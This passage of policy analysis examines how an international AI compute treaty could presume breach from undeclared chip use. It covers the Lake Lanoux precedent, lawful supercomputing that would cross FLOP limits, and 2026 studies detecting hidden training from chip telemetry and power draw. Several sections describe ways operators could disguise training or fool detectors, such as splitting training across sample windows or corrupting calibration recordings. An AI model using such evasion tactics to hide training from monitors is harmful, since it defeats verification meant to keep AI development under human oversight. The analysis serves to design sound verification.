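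However, the comparison holds only if declaring a run has little downside. If declaring a harmless run exposes a state to a presumption of breach, innocent states also have a reason to hide their runs, and hiding becomes weaker evidence of guilt. The heavier presumption for undeclared use therefore works only if declared runs face a light one, such as a presumption that the run needs supervision.

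Even then, some omissions will be innocent, because a government may not know about every small cluster on its territory the way a driver usually knows about a collision. A state that discovers its mistake months later would have a reason to keep quiet if admitting it triggered the heavier presumption. A treaty could waive that presumption for states that correct their declarations before anyone asks, though a state that had already finished a secret run might use the waiver to declare it late and avoid the presumption.

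Making the penalty 20 times as large strengthens the incentive to declare, but it also makes a mistaken finding more harmful, so the treaty body should require a higher probability of breach. Better detection avoids this trade-off because a smaller penalty is enough. If inspectors found 80 per cent of undeclared runs, the penalty would need to be only 1.25 times K.

Undeclared use should carry a heavier presumption than declared use only when the cluster is too large for anyone to have overlooked. Even then, an inspection should come first, and the burden of persuasion should shift to the state only if it refuses the inspection or if inspectors find that the chips could have completed a prohibited run.

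### Good faith and unequal states

A government might object that any such presumption is insulting, because international law presumes that states act in good faith. The best-known support for this comes from a dispute between France and Spain over Lake Lanoux in the Pyrenees. France wanted to dam the lake, raising its capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres, and send the water through a power station into another river basin. A tunnel would return an equal volume to the River Carol before the river reached Spain. Spain feared that the works would make France physically able to cut off the water, and argued that an 1866 treaty required its consent.

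In *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), an arbitral tribunal ruled for France, relying on France's promise to return the water it diverted and on the principle that "bad faith is not presumed". The tribunal observed that technology gives states many means of breaking their promises, but that states had not so far needed permission from threatened neighbours to possess those means, despite the risk of misuse. It compared Spain's claimed right of consent to a veto over what France did on its own territory, and would accept such a restriction only on clear and convincing evidence.

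The *Lake Lanoux* ruling would help a state accused under a vague treaty. If a compute agreement only urged restraint, a tribunal following the ruling would not infer from a large data centre that its owner intended to cheat. But the *Lake Lanoux* tribunal found no rule against France in the treaty or in general international law. States can create such a rule by agreeing to one, and many did so after 1957 when they accepted nuclear inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

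The facts also made French bad faith unlikely. Cutting off the Carol would have dried out French farmland too and invited reprisals along the whole border. Nobody alleged that either country had ever knowingly broken the rules on the water. A state that secretly trained a powerful model would not harm itself in a comparable way, and its rivals might not notice in time to retaliate.

Drafters can further weaken the objection about bad faith by choosing what to presume. A presumption that a model is general-purpose concerns the model, not the government's motives. The MIRI draft's assumption that an unauthorised run aims at superintelligence comes much closer to presuming bad faith, so it needs a stronger justification.

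Shifting the burden could also be unfair to states with less technical capacity. A rich state can pay for tamper-proof logs, trusted computers for re-running work, and engineers to explain the results. A poorer one might obey the treaty and still be unable to prove it. Spain made a related complaint in the Lake Lanoux arbitration, that France's proposed works would replace the equality of the two countries with French dominance. The tribunal answered that the treaty between them guaranteed "only a legal equality and not an equality in fact".

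That answer is less satisfactory when a state's ability to defend itself depends on its technical capacity. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, pay the technical agency's regular budget. Other states therefore don't pay for general monitoring, but the draft doesn't say who would pay for the evidence an accused state needs. A fairer rule would apply the presumption to a cluster only after the agency had installed the recording equipment and trained local staff to use it. States with few chips would also have less computation to account for.

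The ordinary rule also disadvantages poorer states as potential accusers. A country with no spy satellites and a small intelligence service could hardly prove that a great power had trained a prohibited model, but it might be able to point to a declared figure or a gap in a public register. A presumption would let it bring a case on that evidence, if the great power could not veto the hearing.

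## Lawful computation that would be caught

In the example of 10,000 monitored clusters, 1 per cent of the lawful ones set off an alarm, but that figure was an assumption. The real share would depend on what lawful clusters compute and what triggers the alarm. If a large number of operations were enough to trigger it, the presumption would apply to the world's leading scientific computers within weeks.

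### Supercomputers

LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, leads the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the fastest supercomputers. It performs 2.198 × 10^18 operations a second on the list's main test, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Evertiq's *TOP500 Supercomputer List* (2026) counts five machines above 10^18. The MIRI draft's ban on training starts at 10^24 operations. A machine sustaining 10^18 operations a second would pass that level in 11.6 days, and LineShine at its test speed would pass it in 5.3 days, whatever they were computing.

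Slower machines would take only a little longer. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, gives about 3.4 × 10^17 operations a second for the twelfth machine on the list and 2.9 × 10^15 for the last. At those speeds, each of the twelve fastest would pass 10^24 operations within 34 days. Within 41 days, all 500 would pass 10^22, the level at which the draft requires approval for training.

Few scientific programs run that fast. On a second test, which resembles simulations that spend most of their time fetching data from memory, LineShine reached only 2.2 × 10^16 operations a second, 1 per cent of its speed on the main test. At that speed it would need about 526 days to reach 10^24 operations. An accurate count could therefore show that many simulations stayed below 10^24, but an outside estimate might not. An accuser who assumed that the processors ran at 20 per cent of peak speed, the low end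 for training, would overstate the count more than twentyfold.

The MIRI draft would allow simulations of any size, because its limits apply only to training runs. But it also requires states to declare certain chip clusters and open them to monitoring, and its examples of these clusters include "every supercomputer". Inspectors would therefore have to check lawful climate and materials research. If they could not get enough assurance, Article VII(3) would require the operator to switch off the chips.

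LineShine might fall outside the draft's definition of a cluster because it has no GPUs, the type of chip that most AI developers use (James, 2026, *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*). The draft defines clusters as made up of AI chips, which may include other hardware that someone could effectively repurpose for AI, but it is unclear whether LineShine's processors qualify. Its speed on the main test equals that of at least 2,200 H100s, and the draft's limit for an undeclared cluster is 16.

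### Other large computations

Weather and climate simulations solve equations for the movement of air, water and heat. One step in weather forecasting resembles AI training. The computer compares a simulation with observations, calculates how to reduce the error, corrects the starting conditions and repeats. The chips may show a similar pattern of activity, even though the computer is adjusting a description of the atmosphere rather than an AI model.

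Molecular modelling also uses whole machines. LineShine has run 22 applications at full scale, according to 翁. Research using a program called XLSDFT was a finalist for the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific computing. The program's name suggests that it uses density functional theory, a standard way to calculate how electrons behave in molecules and materials.

Answering users' requests takes less computation per token than training does, but a popular service handles many tokens. A model with 405 billion parameters needs about 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP to process each token. If ten million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, the service would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days without changing the model.

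Some narrow scientific models require training on this scale. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither can hold a conversation or write software, so a presumption that they were general-purpose, or aimed at superintelligence, would be false. Governments may have other reasons to control such models, since a system that designs proteins might help someone design a toxin.

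Real AI weather models take much less compute to train than the weather agency's model in the invented example. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, which it published in 2023, on 32 chips for about four weeks. Running at full speed, those chips could have performed at most about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would catch forecasters only if they used about fifty times as much compute to train a model.

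Training self-driving systems could cross the threshold much sooner. Tesla reported in January 2025 that it had finished a training cluster of about 50,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that cluster would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours.

Film studios and designers use chips to calculate how light falls on a scene, a process called rendering. If a studio kept its work on an unreleased film confidential, its records would have a gap that looked like any other gap.

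Classified work is the hardest to clear. El Capitan, the second-fastest machine on the TOP500, mainly simulates nuclear weapons so that the United States does not have to test them. At its benchmark speed, it would pass 10^24 operations in 6.4 days, and the United States would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors examine those simulations.

Better measurements could show that a simulation, a chat service or a rendering job is not training. They would not help the developer of a large protein model prove that it is harmless, because the accusation of having trained a large model would be true.

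### Telling training from other work

Several research groups tried in 2026 to identify training from signals that reveal little about the model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used once-a-second readings from nine counters built into NVIDIA chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around the power cables of one H200, a newer relative of the H100. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the readings of a power meter for an entire data centre. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also measured one H200, but fitted its detector only to declared work, without any examples of training.

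All four tested both undisguised training and training that the operator tried to hide.

| Study | Lawful work tested | Training caught | Lawful work wrongly flagged | Hardest disguise caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inference, simulation, rendering, mining, idle chips | 98.9 per cent | 3.06 per cent | 43 to 87 per cent |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Inference on 17 language models; 25 non-AI tasks | 97 per cent of all samples labelled correctly | Part of the 3 per cent labelled wrongly | 48 to 88 per cent; at least 98 per cent with an extra rule |
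| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated inference | At least 96 per cent | 1 per cent, set in advance | 27 per cent in five minutes; 87 per cent over a day |
| Kimpson | Inference and idle time | At least 99.9 per cent | 0.6 per cent of inference, 0.1 per cent of idle time | At least 99.9 per cent, though no disguise was designed to beat this detector |

These error rates are low for one sample, but a monitor takes many. Rahman and Tajdari's main results use half-minute samples, or 2,880 per chip per day. At an error rate of 3.06 per cent, a chip that never trained anything would produce 88 false flags a day. These false flags would probably cluster in a few unusual programs, so some owners would see almost none while others would see them constantly.

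It is uncertain how well a detector works outside the laboratory that built it. Rahman and Tajdari's results are encouraging. When they trained the detector without examples from one type of chip and then tested it on that type, it labelled at least 99.4 per cent of undisguised work correctly. However, the counters are useful only if the operator cannot falsify them, which would require hardware protections that do not yet exist.

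Gargiulo and Kulp's two published detectors performed much worse when Kimpson ran them on new recordings. The detector that had learned from disguised training misclassified as training every sample from the ordinary stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt. The other wrongly flagged only 2.4 per cent of those samples, but it missed a hidden training run. The two laboratories used different sampling rates and filters, which may explain part of the failure, and an inspector would face such differences at every new site.

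These tests also cover a narrow range of lawful work. Most of Gargiulo and Kulp's 25 non-AI tasks are basic operations such as sorting numbers or multiplying matrices. Rahman and Tajdari included rendering and simple physical simulations, but neither group tested a full climate model running across thousands of chips.

The data-centre meter's false-alarm rate of 1 per cent applies only to the inference workloads that Kimpson and colleagues simulated. They also tested five loads that trained no model, including a non-AI program running in a loop, user requests arriving in a regular rhythm, and a power controller switching up and down. Three classifiers each labelled all five as training in at least 97 per cent of samples.

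Large training runs alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging data, and the classifiers detect this rhythm in the power draw. Lawful work with the same rhythm produces the same reading, so no analysis of the power reading alone could tell the two apart. Data-centre owners rarely publish power measurements, so outsiders don't know how many lawful sites have this rhythm.

Kimpson's approach avoids the problem by testing only whether the chip did something undeclared. During undeclared non-AI work, the alarm was on 99.8 per cent of the time. This was correct, but it was not evidence of training. Kimpson therefore treats an alarm as a reason for inspectors to investigate, like an anomaly in nuclear accounts.

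Investigating every alarm might still be impossible. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If each of the weather agency's 1,000 chips had such a monitor and the rate stayed the same, inspectors would receive about 114 false alarms an hour. A rate based on a single alarm could be badly wrong, so someone would have to measure it properly before a treaty relied on it.

Even a cooperative operator's power data can be ambiguous. *Exploring the Frontiers of Energy Efficiency using Power Management at System Scale* (2024) combined power readings from every GPU in the Frontier supercomputer with its job log, but could not separate all the operations by power alone. *Minos* (2026) groups 18 scientific and machine-learning workloads by their behaviour and predicts their power use with an average error of 4 per cent, but predicting a known program's power use is easier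 than identifying an unknown program from its power use.

Power readings also do not establish how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that these readings put only a loose upper bound on how much computation an operator could have hidden.

None of these methods identifies what kind of model someone is training. Even a perfect detector would label the weather agency's run as training, so the agency would still have to show that the model could only forecast the weather.

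### The cost of a false finding

A shutdown affects everyone who shares a machine. If inspectors suspected one job on LineShine and had the whole machine switched off, research on all 13.8 million of its processor cores would stop.

The damage from a pause also depends on the type of computation. A developer that saves its model regularly can resume a paused training run, so the weather agency might lose several weeks but keep most of the training it had paid for. But if a national weather service cannot run today's simulation, it has no forecast for tomorrow, and running the simulation next week is useless. Clearing the operator would not undo the delay, just as releasing the lawful shipments that US customs officers had stopped did not undo theirs.

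Investigating a classified machine could do more damage than shutting it down. Scher and colleagues list the possible leak of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their agreement. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) warn that states may also see on-site inspections as an intrusion on privacy and sovereignty. If the United States refused to open El Capitan to inspectors, a presumption could turn that refusal into a finding that it had trained a prohibited model.

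Researchers would also avoid work that looked suspicious. A detector like Kimpson's would flag any program that inspectors had not recorded, so a scientist trying a new method would be flagged more often than one reusing an old program. MIRI says it does not want thresholds so low that they interfere with non-AI computing, but a rule about undeclared chip use could interfere with that computing at any threshold.

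Recording the declared work would be hardest for states with few experts. Kimpson found that a detector based on recordings from a single day wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days, so inspectors would need several sessions for each program. They would also have to watch each session, because an operator could secretly train a model during the recording and so teach the detector to accept training. An AI company that serves one model might have only a few kinds of work to record, but LineShine supports more than 220 scientific applications. If each needed three one-day sessions, the recordings would take more than 660 days of an inspector's time.

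Shared equipment could reduce this burden. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that building a demonstration version of its network recorder would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A treaty body could pay for that work and supply the finished devices, though each state would still need people who could explain an unusual record.

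### Narrower definitions

The simplest remedy is to require proof of training before any presumption arises. This would protect simulation, rendering and inference, but it would also encourage violators to disguise training as one of them. In one round of Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the disguises included imitations of scientific calculations and cryptocurrency mining. Their original detector caught between 0 and 91 per cent of the training, depending on the disguise. After they gave it examples of other disguises, it caught between 80 and 100 per cent of the training under disguises it had not seen.

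A treaty could also limit the presumption to models that produce language or software, which would exempt ESM3 and the weather agency. But a developer might then train a general-purpose model and give users access only to its weather forecasts. Inspectors would have to test the model itself to discover this, because the public service would look harmless.

Limiting the rule to GPUs and similar AI chips would exempt LineShine and many older scientific machines. But China built LineShine while US export controls restricted its access to American GPUs, which shows how quickly a state can switch to other hardware when it has a reason to. A treaty that counted only GPUs would encourage states that wanted to evade it to make the same switch.

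### Safe harbours

A safe harbour for particular purposes, such as the exemptions that the MIRI draft allows for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, would spare developers from defending each run. But a developer could use an exempt label to train a more general model. A driving model that can follow spoken instructions, read signs and plan a journey has some of the abilities of a general-purpose model, and its developer could keep adding others. The exemption should therefore end if the finished model can do much more than the exempt task.

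Safe harbours for hardware are easier to check, because inspectors can count chips and cables. Scher and Thiergart suggest excluding sites that are incapable of large training runs, but warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a model together. A single site of that size could reach a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP, since 5,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would take under six days.

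Scher and Thiergart's other option is to connect chips in small groups, for example of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to anything outside it. A group of 128 H100s would need about 226 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only a little over two days to reach 10^22. This arrangement would suit a company that only answers users' requests, but it would not work for a large weather simulation, in which thousands of processors must exchange data constantly.

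### Advance approval

With approval before training, the weather agency would know its run was allowed before it spent any money. But a dishonest agency could use the same approval to explain why 1,000 chips were busy, so inspectors would still need to rerun samples of the approved work.

Approval can also be slow. If 30 days of silence counted as consent, as in the treaty text that accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a state could hide a dangerous application among hundreds of harmless ones submitted at once. The treaty body could limit how many applications each state may have open, but a country with many universities would then have to make some wait.

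### Error margins

A margin for error can also make a detector miss what it is meant to catch. Kimpson's detector, when properly set up, caught all 188 short training episodes hidden in a day of inference. Kimpson then left idle time out of the recordings from which the detector learned to recognize lawful work, but included it in those that set the alarm level. This raised the level until idle chips no longer set off the alarm. The detector then missed all 188 episodes, and it raised no false alarms that might have revealed the fault.

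Inspectors can guard against this by running a known training job and checking that the alarm goes off. The test is only a partial safeguard, because an easily recognised job may set off the alarm when a well-hidden job would not.

Violators could also use a published margin to work out how much they can hide. When Rahman and Tajdari gave their hypothetical evader full knowledge of an earlier detector, the evader placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second samples, so that training filled less than half of each. Tactics like this evaded the detector up to 94 per cent of the time until they retrained it. Inspectors could randomise the sampling times and keep them secret, but an accused state would then find it harder to check that the test was fair.

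### Consequences that rise with the evidence

If an alarm led first to a question and only then to an inspection, most false alarms would mean no more than some paperwork for an innocent operator. Wasil and colleagues leave the design of proportionate responses to future work.

Waiting for clarification can take too long. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in under three days, and the MIRI draft allows five days for clarification. The treaty body could require the operator to preserve its records immediately and, for the largest clusters, to slow the connections between chips during the investigation. But slower connections would stop a large simulation almost as effectively as a shutdown.

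### Compensation

Paying operators for mistaken shutdowns would spread the cost of false alarms across all the states that benefit from the treaty. If an H100 rented for $2 an hour, a 30-day shutdown of the weather agency's 1,000 chips would cost about $1.4 million. Having to pay might also make inspectors more careful.

Having to compensate operators for stopping lawful work might make a treaty body with a small budget hesitate to stop a suspicious run. A hostile state could also drain the budget by making lawful work look like training. Limiting payment to operators that had declared their chips and answered promptly would discourage this. Compensation would do little to remedy the more serious harms, such as the exposure of a nuclear secret or a missed storm warning.

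### Scheduled reviews

MIRI intends its thresholds to change as knowledge improves, and warns that setting them too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". Regular reviews would be more useful if the treaty body published how often lawful work had triggered the presumption, and what kind of work it was. Negotiators might find, for example, that protein models accounted for most of the mistaken presumptions, and raise the threshold for those models alone.

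Fixed review dates would let developers time their training runs around changes to the limits. A developer that expected a lower limit in January could start its largest run in December. Separate limits for different kinds of model would also give developers a reason to misdescribe their work. A company could mix protein sequences into a language model's training data and claim the higher limit, and inspectors would have to test the finished model to detect this.
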